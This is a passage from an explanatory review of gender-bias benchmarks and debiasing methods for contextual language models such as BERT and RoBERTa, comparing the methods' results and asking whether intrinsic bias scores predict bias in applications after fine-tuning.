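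Both benchmarks count preferences without measuring their strength. If an edit reduces the odds in favour of "soft" from 4:1 to 1.1:1, the StereoSet score doesn't change. A score of 50 can also result from strong biases that cancel out, so Meade and colleagues warn that these tests can detect bias but cannot show its absence. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, so the sampling error of its gender score is about 3 points.

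The items are also imperfect. Crowd workers recruited by Nangia and colleagues checked samples from both collections and judged 80 percent of the CrowS-Pairs examples valid, compared with 62 percent for StereoSet. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated pairs can't capture bias that develops over a longer text. Researchers still use StereoSet, but *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) points out that it does not locate bias inside a model.

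### The five methods

SentenceDebias, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extends Hard-Debias from words to sentences:

1. Choose pairs of gendered words, such as "man" and "woman".
2. Find natural sentences that contain one of the words, and make a copy of each with the other word.
3. Compute the model's vector for every sentence, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the matched sentences differ.
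4. Subtract the component along these directions from each new sentence vector.

The method omits the equalise step because nobody can list all the sentences that would need a partner. The printed formula for step 3 seems to contain an error. It subtracts the mean of each gender group from the vectors in that group, which would remove the average gender difference before the analysis begins. The paper's pseudocode has a different subscript, which suggests that the method subtracts the mean of each matched pair.

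INLP, the second projection method, repeatedly trains a gender classifier and removes the directions it uses. Meade and colleagues trained 80 classifiers in a row for BERT and for RoBERTa, using 10,000 sentences with male words, 10,000 with female words and 10,000 with neither. The procedure removes at least 80 of the 768 dimensions in each model's representations.

CDA adds a copy of each training sentence with the gender swapped, so that "She is a nurse" also appears as "He is a nurse". Meade and colleagues applied it to a tenth of English Wikipedia and trained the finished models for another 2,000 steps, with 512 text sequences per step.

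*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) proposed the dropout method, which switches off more of the network at random during training to keep a model from learning accidental associations between words. According to *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023), it may also keep the model from learning useful associations. Meade and colleagues trained with dropout for as long as with CDA, but on unswapped text.

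Self-Debias, from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), works only when the model predicts words. The model processes a text once as it is and once after a prefix stating that the text discriminates against people because of their gender. If the prefix raises the probability of "soft" from 0.10 to 0.30 but leaves "determined" at 0.08, Self-Debias lowers the probability of "soft" in the original text. Because the method leaves the model's weights and vectors unchanged, SEAT cannot measure its effect, and a classifier built on those vectors does not benefit from it.

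### Results for BERT

The SEAT column gives the average effect size across six gender tests, and the GLUE column gives the average score on nine language tasks after fine-tuning.

| BERT-base | SEAT | StereoSet, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender | Language modelling | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 | 77.74 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 80.63 | 76.76 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 84.20 | 77.81 |
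| CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 83.08 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 83.04 | 76.28 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 84.09 | – |

INLP did best on all three bias measures. It cut the SEAT average by two thirds, and none of the six tests was statistically significant afterward. But BERT with INLP still preferred the stereotypical option in 57.25 percent of StereoSet's gender items, which closed only 29 percent of the gap to 50 percent, the score for no preference. SentenceDebias reduced the SEAT average by 30 percent and the StereoSet gap by 9 percent.

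CDA and dropout made the SEAT average worse. Meade and colleagues suggest that projection does better on this test because it is designed to remove all gender information. A model trained with CDA still has to represent gender.

In another study, *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) trained BERT with CDA on a smaller collection of Wikipedia text, and the results varied by test. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.25 to 55.34. One SEAT effect size fell from 0.78 to 0.03, while another rose from 0.94 to 1.24. The original study of dropout also reported better results than Meade and colleagues did. In BERT-large, dropout weakened a correlation between gender and the model's decisions about which person a pronoun refers to. The correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10, but accuracy on the task also fell, from 93 to 88 percent.

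### Results for RoBERTa

| RoBERTa-base | SEAT | StereoSet, gender | CrowS-Pairs, gender | Language modelling | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.940 | 66.32 | 60.15 | 88.93 | 81.28 |
| INLP | 0.823 | 60.82 | 55.17 | 88.23 | 81.22 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.846 | 62.77 | 52.11 | 88.94 | 81.40 |
| CDA | 0.880 | 64.43 | 56.32 | 88.83 | 80.97 |
| Dropout | 1.074 | 66.26 | 59.39 | 88.81 | 79.17 |
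| Self-Debias | – | 65.04 | 57.09 | 88.26 | – |

Meade and colleagues describe RoBERTa's results as similar to BERT's, but the sizes of the changes are very different. INLP reduced RoBERTa's SEAT average by only 12 percent, and five of the six tests remained significant after every method. On StereoSet, INLP lowered RoBERTa's score by 5.5 points and BERT's by 3.0, while SentenceDebias lowered them by 3.6 and 0.9. Projection therefore changed RoBERTa's word predictions more than BERT's, even though it hardly worked when judged by SEAT. RoBERTa also started out more biased, and its StereoSet score after INLP was still slightly above unedited BERT's.

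Both projections lowered RoBERTa's StereoSet score more than either kind of retraining, CDA or dropout. CDA had a small effect, with an average score of 63.99 over three training runs and a standard deviation of 0.41, while dropout had practically none.

The study has no control that removes random directions, which matters most for INLP. On GloVe, removing extra random dimensions lowered WEAT scores, as INLP's extra rounds did. Some of INLP's advantage over SentenceDebias may therefore come from the number of dimensions it removes rather than the gender information in them.

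Meade and colleagues call Self-Debias the strongest method overall, partly because it reduced racial and religious bias more consistently. For race, INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 62.33 to 67.96, and SentenceDebias raised RoBERTa's from 63.57 to 65.12. For gender, however, both projection methods lowered RoBERTa's StereoSet score more than Self-Debias did. Self-Debias also moved both of ALBERT's gender scores further from 50, so the claim that it improves all the benchmarks is too strong.

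### Why the benchmarks disagree

SEAT compares the edited vectors directly, while StereoSet tests which words the model predicts from them. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender, and the vectors are (1, 1) for "This is Amy", (−1, 1) for "This is John" and (1, 2) for a sentence about home. The home sentence has a cosine of 0.95 with the Amy sentence and 0.32 with the John sentence. Removing the first coordinate makes both cosines 1, so the measured association disappears.

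Suppose the vector at the blank in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" is (0.8, 2), where the second coordinate distinguishes softness from determination. The model scores each word by the inner product of this vector with the word's output vector. If the output vector of "soft" minus that of "determined" is (0.1, 1), "soft" leads by 2.08. The projection removes the first coordinate, which only reduces the lead to 2. As with next-sentence prediction, the projection comes too late, because earlier layers have already turned the information about girls into a prediction about their character.

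The same edit can change the CrowS-Pairs score much more, because Meade and colleagues compare the probabilities of the gendered words themselves. If the output vectors of "female" and "male" differ by (1, 0.1), the gap in the example falls from 1 to 0.2. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. SentenceDebias removed 68 percent of BERT's distance from 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 9 percent on StereoSet. For RoBERTa, it removed 79 percent on CrowS-Pairs and 22 percent on StereoSet.

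This doesn't explain why RoBERTa's SEAT scores stayed high. One possible reason is that SEAT's effect size is a ratio of the difference between the groups to the standard deviation. If an edit halves every association, both terms halve and the effect size stays the same. RoBERTa's vectors also have very high cosines with one another, so a large effect size can correspond to tiny differences in cosine. A projection could shrink these differences without lowering the SEAT score.

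### How a weaker model can look less biased

A model that chooses at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50 on StereoSet, so Meade and colleagues consider a fall in that score ambiguous if language modelling also gets worse. INLP raised BERT's perplexity on hidden words from 4.47 to 6.15. SentenceDebias raised it only to 4.48, but more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5.

A rough calculation shows how much of an improvement such damage could explain. If a method replaces a fraction q of a model's choices with coin flips, the stereotype score and the language modelling score each move a fraction q of the way towards 50.

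| Model and method | q implied by language modelling | Expected fall in stereotype score | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, CDA | 32% | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| BERT, INLP | 10% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| RoBERTa, INLP | 2% | 0.3 | 5.5 |

By this estimate, damage to the model explains most of ALBERT's improvement, about a third of BERT's and very little of RoBERTa's. The estimate is crude, because choosing between "soft" and "determined" is harder than rejecting "fish", and a damaged model may lose the finer distinction first. Still, the RoBERTa result is the study's clearest evidence that projection reduced stereotyped predictions without making the model much worse.

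Most GLUE scores changed little, and Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps models relearn what debiasing removed. But GLUE tasks rarely depend on a person's gender. Neither GLUE nor the language modelling score can show whether an edited model still connects "she" with "mother".

### Retraining towards perpendicular vectors

Kaneko and Bollegala use the idea behind projection as a training goal. For layer i, the loss that pushes stereotyped words towards being perpendicular to gendered ones is

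L_i = Σ (v_i(a)·E_i(t, x))²

Here E_i(t, x) is the vector of a stereotyped word t in a sentence x, and v_i(a) is the average vector of a gendered word a over many sentences. The sum covers all stereotyped words, their sentences and all gendered words. A second term limits the damage:

L_reg = Σ |E_i(w, x) − E_i,original(w, x)|²

This sum covers every word w and every layer, but only in sentences that contain a gendered word. The total loss is 0.2 L_i + 0.8 L_reg. Word vectors in sentences with gendered words therefore stay close to their originals, but no term directly keeps the vector of "nurse" close to its original in the sentences used for debiasing.

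Kaneko and Bollegala applied the first loss either to the stereotyped word alone (token-level) or to every word in the sentence (sentence-level). They tried both versions on the first layer, the last layer and all layers, and the token-level version on all layers worked best overall. In RoBERTa, it cut the SEAT effect size for careers and family by more than half, while the sentence-level version raised it slightly, from 1.21 to 1.27. They attribute the difference to the token-level version correcting the stereotyped word more directly.

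The choice of which layers to train mattered less when bias was measured at every layer instead of just the last. For science and arts, training all of RoBERTa's layers gave an effect size of 0.02 at the last layer but an average of 0.61 across layers. Training only the first layer gave an average of 0.59. The last-layer score therefore overstates how thoroughly the method removed bias.

A second measurement suggested that RoBERTa was under-debiased. Kaneko and Bollegala compared each stereotyped word with gendered words by their similarity to male and female vectors. A score of 0 means the word has no gender information, and 1 means it has as much as a gendered word. Before debiasing, stereotyped words scored near 1. Debiasing moved those in BERT towards 0 together, but left those in RoBERTa scattered from 0 to about 1. In ALBERT, they clustered around 0, which Kaneko and Bollegala describe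 as over-debiasing.

The loss may be poorly suited to RoBERTa. It pushes "nurse" to be perpendicular to "he" and to "she" separately, not just to the difference between them. Suppose he = (10, 1), she = (10, −1) and nurse = (10, −0.5), where the large first coordinate is common to all words. The two squared inner products add up to 20,000.5. Removing the gender coordinate from "nurse" reduces the sum only to 20,000, so nearly all of the loss comes from the common coordinate. RoBERTa's high average cosines suggest that its embeddings have such a large common component.

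This would also help explain why the method hurt RoBERTa's performance on language tasks so much, lowering the average by about 12 points with the intended words and about 14 with random ones. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa is sensitive to fine-tuning, but that may not fully explain the drop. CDA also retrains the model, yet it lowered RoBERTa's GLUE average by only 0.3 points in the comparison by Meade and colleagues. The two studies used different data and training settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the loss function was at least part of the problem.

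### Retraining on gender-balanced text

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect of CDA than Meade and colleagues found. The study measured how unevenly models predict "he" and "she" in 51 templates such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer". For each of 60 occupations, it averaged the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over all templates. The final score is the average of the absolute values of these 60 results.

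The team collected news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of the 60 occupations, added gender-swapped copies, and retrained the models on them for 200 passes. BERT-base's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, meaning that one pronoun was typically 2.4 times as probable as the other before retraining and 1.06 times as probable afterwards. BERT-large's score fell from 1.98 to 0.15. Retraining on "his" and "her" reduced BERT-base's score for those words from 2.51 to 0.36. BERT-base's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews was 92.3 percent before the "he" and "she" retraining and 92.4 percent after it.

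RoBERTa-base had a he–she score of 1.64, so one pronoun was typically 3.1 times as probable as the other. RoBERTa-large scored 0.79. Hossain and colleagues did not retrain either model because RoBERTa splits some occupations into several word pieces. The splitting makes hidden occupations hard to predict, but it doesn't prevent training on swapped pronouns. Meade and colleagues had already applied CDA to RoBERTa, lowering its StereoSet score by 1.9 points and its CrowS-Pairs score by 3.8. Hossain and colleagues measured the fall from 1.27 to 0.08 in BERT, and their study doesn't show that RoBERTa would match it.

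The amount of training probably doesn't explain the gap between the two CDA studies. Hossain and colleagues had 3,242 sentences and their swapped copies, so 200 passes gave them about 1.3 million training examples. Meade and colleagues used about 1 million, from a much broader collection of text. The more important difference is that Hossain and colleagues trained on the same occupations and pronouns that they tested. The template sentences were new, but they didn't test any occupations that were absent from the training text.

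The score can also miss some bias, because it averages over templates before taking absolute values. If an occupation favours "he" by a factor of two in half the templates and "she" by the same factor in the other half, its score is zero. In the reverse test, where the model predicts a hidden occupation, the probabilities also became more even after retraining. This is useful evidence, but the test again used occupations from the training set.

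*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* tests a different kind of retraining, which blocks attention between gendered words and other nouns. BERT predicts hidden nouns without seeing the gendered words, and hidden gendered words without seeing the nouns. One version adds a penalty that makes the scores of pairs such as "he" and "she" more equal. Without the penalty, the share of WinoBias sentences in which BERT scored the stereotype higher fell from 53.5 to 50.8 percent for type 1 and from 60.6 to 52.3 percent for type 2. With it, the shares were 51.5 and 54.0 percent. The version with the penalty gained 0.8 points on sentiment classification but lost 3.5 on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

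Researchers are still refining CDA, for example in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

### Text-embedding models

Text-embedding models turn a whole sentence or passage into one vector, usually for search or clustering. Many are built on contextual models, but the application uses only the final vector and compares it with others by cosine similarity. Editing that vector is like editing a static embedding table, because no later layer can restore what the edit removes. An improvement on SEAT is also more relevant to a search engine than to a model that predicts words.

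Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tried to reduce bias in 19 such models by changing only the input. Uriot added the sentence "This person's gender is unknown" to a neutral text about a person's profession. In other versions, the added text said that the person was a woman or a man. Uriot then counted how often stereotypically female and male occupations were closer to words for the matching gender.

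Models that ranked higher on a general benchmark of text embeddings were more biased without the extra sentence, but they also responded better to added context. The models easily represented statements that the person was a woman or a man, but had difficulty with statements that the gender was unknown. This limits the method, because debiasing depends on statements that the gender is unknown. Uriot also found that two directions often captured a concept such as gender, age or wealth much better than one, so a single projection may not be enough for these models either.

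For search, Uriot proposes using the added context to decide how many passages to return, so that the results include all relevant male, female and neutral passages. This corrects the search results without retraining the model or changing the stored vectors, which remain biased.

### Compute, data and word lists

Projection takes little compute because it doesn't change the model's weights. In the study by Meade and colleagues, SentenceDebias needed only vectors for sentences from 2.5 percent of Wikipedia, and INLP also needed 80 small classifiers. CDA and dropout required about a million training sequences. Self-Debias needs no training, but it runs the model a second time for each prediction.

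Liang, Li and colleagues point out that one machine can retrain GloVe in a few hours, while BERT's original training took hundreds of machines several weeks. Correcting the text and training again is therefore a realistic alternative to projection for a static embedding. For RoBERTa, the practical choice is usually between projection and a short period of further training, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. Kaneko and Bollegala could run their further-training method on one consumer graphics card with about 88,000 sentences.

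Every method here except dropout and Self-Debias needs a word list. Meade and colleagues used the same list of paired words, such as "king" and "queen", for CDA, INLP and SentenceDebias. The list treats gender as binary, and the approach doesn't carry over easily to languages such as French, where swapping a noun's gender can require changes to the words around it. Self-Debias uses a description of the unwanted behaviour instead of a list, so it depends on the model's ability to recognise that behaviour.

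The lists can also make a method look better than it is. The one that Meade and colleagues used includes "male" and "female", the words that differ in the astrophysicist example from CrowS-Pairs. Kaneko and Bollegala chose their training settings using development data from the careers-and-family SEAT test, then reported results on the same test. Testing on occupations, names and gendered words not used in fitting, training or tuning would better show whether a method had changed more than the patterns its developers selected.

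## Bias in applications after fine-tuning

SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in a model's vectors or word predictions. Extrinsic bias is bias in an application's decisions, such as when software that reads biographies recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Much debiasing work assumes that reducing intrinsic bias also reduces extrinsic bias.

### WEAT and application bias in static embeddings

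*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, tested this assumption on word2vec and fastText. The team built a coreference system for English and hate speech detectors for English and Spanish tweets. They kept the word vectors fixed while training each system, so training could not undo changes made to the vectors.

Researchers used two methods to create embeddings with many levels of bias. Dataset balancing removes some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", before the embedding is trained. Attract-Repel edits finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". Reversing either method makes the embedding more biased. For each version, the researchers compared the WEAT effect size with the application's gaps in recall (the share of correct answers it finds) and precision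 (the share of its answers that are correct).

Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between WEAT and bias in applications held in all conditions. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias in coreference for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, its correlation with the recall gap was positive for embeddings changed by Attract-Repel and negative for those changed by balancing. For gender bias in Spanish, there was no positive correlation. On English tweets, with unedited embeddings, the fastText detector was 10 points more precise for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, whereas the word2vec detector was 4 points more precise for hate speech aimed at women.

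Part of the problem was that WEAT compared words such as "math" and "arts", while the coreference test used occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and computed WEAT on the coreference test's own occupations and pronouns. The rank correlation between the two tests was between 0.83 and 0.91 with these words, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard WEAT lists.

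The high figures were obtained under favourable conditions, because Katô and Miyao used an expanded list of the same occupations and pronouns to vary the embeddings' bias. Even then, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero produced a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For gender bias in hate speech detection, the correlations were only −0.14 to 0.33 with matched words. One explanation Katô and Miyao offer is that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the detector's decision depends on more than the associations of single words.

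Neither study tested projection. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left it out because it barely changes which words are neighbours, so they expected it to lower WEAT scores without affecting applications. Wang and colleagues found otherwise for one coreference system, which became less biased on WinoBias after Hard-Debias. The weak correlations therefore show that WEAT poorly predicts bias in applications, but they don't show that projection fails in static embeddings.

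### The true-positive-rate gap

Most studies of contextual models use occupation classification, in which a model predicts a person's occupation from a biography. The true positive rate (TPR) for an occupation y and a gender g is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier recognises:

TPR(y, g) = P(prediction = y | occupation = y, gender = g)

The TPR gap is the difference between the true positive rates for women and men. Suppose a test set contains 200 female and 800 male surgeons, and the classifier recognises 120 of the women and 624 of the men. The rates are 60 and 78 percent, so the gap is 18 percentage points. Some studies report the ratio instead, which here is 78/60, or 1.3. A recruiter who used this classifier to find surgeons would miss 40 percent of the women and 22 percent of the men.

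The measure includes only actual surgeons, so the larger number of male surgeons doesn't create a gap by itself. It also doesn't count people the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons, such as nurses.

### Debiasing RoBERTa through its task data

Orgad and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data instead of editing RoBERTa's vectors, then measured both kinds of bias. Their first intrinsic measure was compression, which is higher when a probe can extract gender more easily from the vectors. The second was CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual models that combines effect sizes from many random samples of sentences. They used CEAT's test of career and family words.

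The researchers also tested whether debiasing had changed RoBERTa itself or only the classifier on top. They froze the fine-tuned RoBERTa, discarded the classifier and trained a new one on the original, unbalanced biographies. The table gives the average TPR gap in percentage points, calculated from the study's totals for 28 occupations.

| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Compression | CEAT | TPR gap | TPR gap with new classifier |
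|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Repeated to balance gender | 8.52 | 0.29 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Dropped to balance gender | 3.57 | 0.22 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Dropping biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men reduced the gap most, and accuracy stayed at 86.1 percent. But much of the improvement disappeared with the new classifier. Orgad and colleagues call this debiasing mostly cosmetic, which is a little too strong, since the gap was still 1.1 points smaller than for the model fine-tuned on the original data. The model trained on repeated biographies had the highest compression, and with the new classifier it also had the largest gap. Removing names and gendered words reduced the gap less at first, but the reduction remained with the new classifier.

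Compression therefore predicted the gap better after retraining than before. Across individual training runs, it accounted for 5 percent of the variation in the total TPR gap before retraining and 45 percent afterwards. CEAT accounted for less than 4 percent in both cases.

In another experiment, the team trained only a linear classifier and left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged. The average gap was 11.0 points with the original biographies and 5.8 points when they removed some biographies to balance gender. RoBERTa's vectors were identical in both systems, so no measurement of those vectors could have predicted the difference.

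For coreference, adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences cut the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After the final part of the system was retrained on the original data, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 without the swapped copies, so the change to the vectors had lasted. Replacing names with neutral labels did not help by itself.

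Compression accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the coreference gap, and CEAT for 25 percent. The choice of probe may explain why the figure for compression was so high. In the biographies, the probe predicted the person's actual gender, but for coreference it predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation word, with the pronouns hidden, which is much closer to the bias in the application. The high figure also depends largely on the difference between models trained with and without swapped sentences, which form two separate groups.

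The correlation depends heavily on the choice of text. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) later measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of the task's own data and found practically no correlation with the application's bias (r² = 0.025). Comparisons between models are also inconsistent. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure don't necessarily correlate across 19 contextual models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports a strong correlation between a variant of WEAT and bias in occupation classification, and a weaker one for CrowS-Pairs, but it compared only five models. Dawkins and colleagues found that even two application-related scores can be unrelated, in their case next-sentence prediction and inference in BERT.

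### Debiasing before fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a reduction in bias made before fine-tuning lasts afterward. They applied SentenceDebias to RoBERTa's word vectors and then fine-tuned the model on biographies without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much more strongly RoBERTa associated each occupation with "she" than with "he".

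The projection reduced this association, but the TPR ratios hardly changed. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons as female ones. The team also varied the strength of the edit with a multiplier γ:

h′ = h − γ(h·v)v

At γ = 50, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the pattern in the undebiased model. This test is less severe than the large value of γ suggests. For a word's vector h and a gender direction v of length 1, the new component along v is (1 − γ)(h·v), or −49 times the original. The full method sums over several directions. Only γ = 1 deletes the component. At any other value, the information remains, on a different scale, and later layers can learn to reverse the change. The more relevant finding is that the ratios were roughly the same at every strength.

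A RoBERTa model that started fine-tuning with random weights provides stronger evidence that the task data can create the bias. It had no pretraining to inherit stereotypes from, yet after fine-tuning its pattern of bias correlated at 0.93 with that of the pretrained model. Its accuracy was lower, at 80.4 percent compared with 86.3 percent.

Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare the two possible sources of bias:

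log(TPR of women / TPR of men) = β₀ + β₁ × (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ × (share of women in the task data) + controls

The share of women in the task data had a much larger effect on the TPR ratio than the bias before fine-tuning did. A 10 percent increase in the share corresponded to a 6.5 percent increase in the ratio. A large reduction in the bias before fine-tuning, equal to what SentenceDebias achieved for nurses, corresponded to a change of only 0.5 percent.

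However, balancing the number of women and men had little effect in this study. The pattern of bias after balancing had a correlation of 0.94 with the original pattern. This seems to conflict with Orgad and colleagues' finding that dropping biographies reduced the gap by a third. One difference is that their biographies still contained pronouns. Balancing can stop a classifier from linking "she" to nursing, but it doesn't change how people write about female and male surgeons. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a real improvement, because the correlation would be 1 even if every gap shrank by half.

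*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) tested SentenceDebias, CDA and Kaneko and Bollegala's retraining method on BERT-large and ALBERT-large. None of them significantly narrowed the TPR gap on its own. Removing or swapping gendered words in the task data did, and using CDA in both pretraining and the task data worked best.

Tokpo and colleagues also criticise how Steed and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning. That test compares the probabilities of "he" and "she", and SentenceDebias makes the pronouns themselves more alike, so the score can fall even if "surgeon" keeps its gender association. When Tokpo and colleagues predicted the occupation from the pronoun instead, SentenceDebias still had the lowest bias score. The original measurement is therefore less reliable, but the projection may still have had an effect.

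SentenceDebias did improve one measure in the study, which was how much a prediction changed when the gendered words in a biography were replaced with those of the other gender. It was the only one of the three methods that significantly reduced this change. SentenceDebias removes gender from the sentence vector that the classifier receives, so swapping "she" for "he" affects the prediction less. The TPR gap can remain because biographies of real women and men differ in many other words.

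Some forms of debiasing before fine-tuning still reduce bias afterwards. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with a method that reduces bias, then fine-tuned it again for other tasks. According to Steed and colleagues, this reduced bias on the later tasks. The first fine-tuning changes the model's weights through training on a task, so its success doesn't contradict the weak results for projection.

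Debiasing static embeddings also gives mixed results on biographies. According to Tokpo and colleagues, a 2019 study by Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi found that standard Hard-Debias on GloVe could make occupation classification less fair, while a stronger version gave the fairest results and kept accuracy high.

### How fine-tuning restores the association

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to improve its predictions on the task data. If most nurses in the data are women, gender information helps predict who is a nurse. When the weights are free to change, training can rebuild a gender signal from the dimensions that a projection left in place. It can also restore the removed direction unless the projection is still applied during training.

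The model doesn't need a pronoun, or even a clear representation of gender, to learn the association. Suppose the task data contain equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and women make up 90 percent of the nurses and 15 percent of the surgeons. In both occupations, 60 percent of the women's biographies and 20 percent of the men's mention children. The share of biographies that mention children is

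- nurses: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 56 percent
- surgeons: 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 26 percent

A classifier without access to gender will learn that a mention of children suggests nursing, because women mention children more often and make up a larger share of nurses than of surgeons. Among people of the same gender, the mention doesn't help predict occupation. Since 60 percent of female surgeons and only 20 percent of male surgeons mention children, the classifier will miss more of the women. If the developer drops biographies until half the people in each occupation are women, 40 percent of the biographies in each occupation will mention children, and the mention will no longer help predict occupation.

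Biographies contain many indirect cues to gender. After Orgad and colleagues removed names and gendered words, a probe could still identify a person's gender from RoBERTa's vectors 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.7 percent before. The remaining cues included words typical of mostly female or mostly male occupations. Even among nurses, "midwife" was associated with women, and "emergency" and "forces" with men. This also helps explain why decisions can stay biased after ordinary fine-tuning even when gender becomes harder to predict from the vectors. The model can use the cues that help with the task without representing gender in a form that a probe can easily detect.

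### Erasure on frozen vectors

A developer can avoid re-learning in the model by freezing it, editing its final vectors and training only a linear classifier on them. If the edit achieves linear guardedness, every score this classifier can learn has the same average for women and men. In the example, the classifier could still use mentions of children, but other features would have to offset their effect so that the average nursing score was the same for women and men.

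This limit holds only for the data used for fitting. It doesn't guarantee a true positive rate (TPR) gap of zero, because the gap compares women and men within an occupation. LEACE, for example, reduced the gap for BERT but didn't eliminate it.

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen vectors from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The task was to predict from its text whether an answer on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites had received a high score. No one had answers in both the training and test data, so the results show whether an edit works for new people.

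They compared two ways of choosing the directions to remove. SAL finds the directions in which the vectors vary most closely with a label, such as gender. With two groups, it removes two directions, which is enough to equalise the group means in the fitting sample. H-SAL replaces the label with the vector of the user's profile text and removes 50 directions. It multiplies each answer's vector x by the matching profile vector h and averages the results:

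Ω = (1/n) Σ x hᵀ

The main directions of this matrix are those in which answers and profiles vary together. Removing them lets a developer debias a model without knowing anyone's gender, but it can also discard useful information that the profile shares with the answer. As a control, the team removed 50 random directions.

The score combines the TPR gaps for the two possible answers, "helpful" and "unhelpful", by taking their root mean square. If the gaps are 6 and 8 points, the score is √((6² + 8²)/2) ≈ 7.1. The table gives the scores for gender, averaged over the three models.

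| Community | Unedited | Random directions | SAL | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

Neither method reduced the gender gap much. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in the unedited models. That explanation fits Stack Overflow and Mathematics but not Super User, where the gender gap was the largest of the five they studied. For BERT alone, H-SAL increased the gender gap in three of the four communities, including a rise from 6.7 to 9.5 points on English.

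Small samples are a more likely explanation for the two larger gaps. The Super User test set had 188 women and 188 men, and the English one had 266 of each. With one answer per person, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 or 7 points in groups of this size. The classifiers were also right only 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The team inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names from England and Wales, which adds errors to the labels.

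SAL worked much better for reputation, the score that users earn on Stack Overflow. It reduced the gap between users with high and low reputation from 8.6 to 0.2 points, while accuracy fell from 69.2 to 68.4 percent. Removing random directions left a gap of 7.7 points. The reputation result is far more precise because each group had about 20,000 test users. It shows that erasure on frozen vectors can change a linear classifier's decisions about new people, but it doesn't show that the same would happen for gender.

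### Untested tasks and groups

These experiments cover only a few applications, mainly coreference, occupation classification and detecting abusive text. Most use English and treat gender as binary, with labels taken from pronouns or names. They therefore provide no evidence on how debiasing affects non-binary people, and very little on other languages. None measures real decisions, such as whether a recruiter contacts someone.

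The two studies also don't compare static and contextual models under equal conditions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept static vectors frozen but didn't test projection, while Steed and colleagues tested projection but fine-tuned RoBERTa afterwards. A fairer comparison would apply the same projection to GloVe and RoBERTa and train the same classifier on both, once with RoBERTa frozen and once with it unfrozen. That would separate the effect of contextual vectors from that of fine-tuning.

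Many current applications prompt a language model without changing its weights. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) argues that the findings on fine-tuned models may not hold for these applications, and that fair pretraining matters more when no later training changes the model. Measuring bias in the application itself is still necessary, because an intrinsic bias score can change while the model's behaviour in an application stays the same, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.
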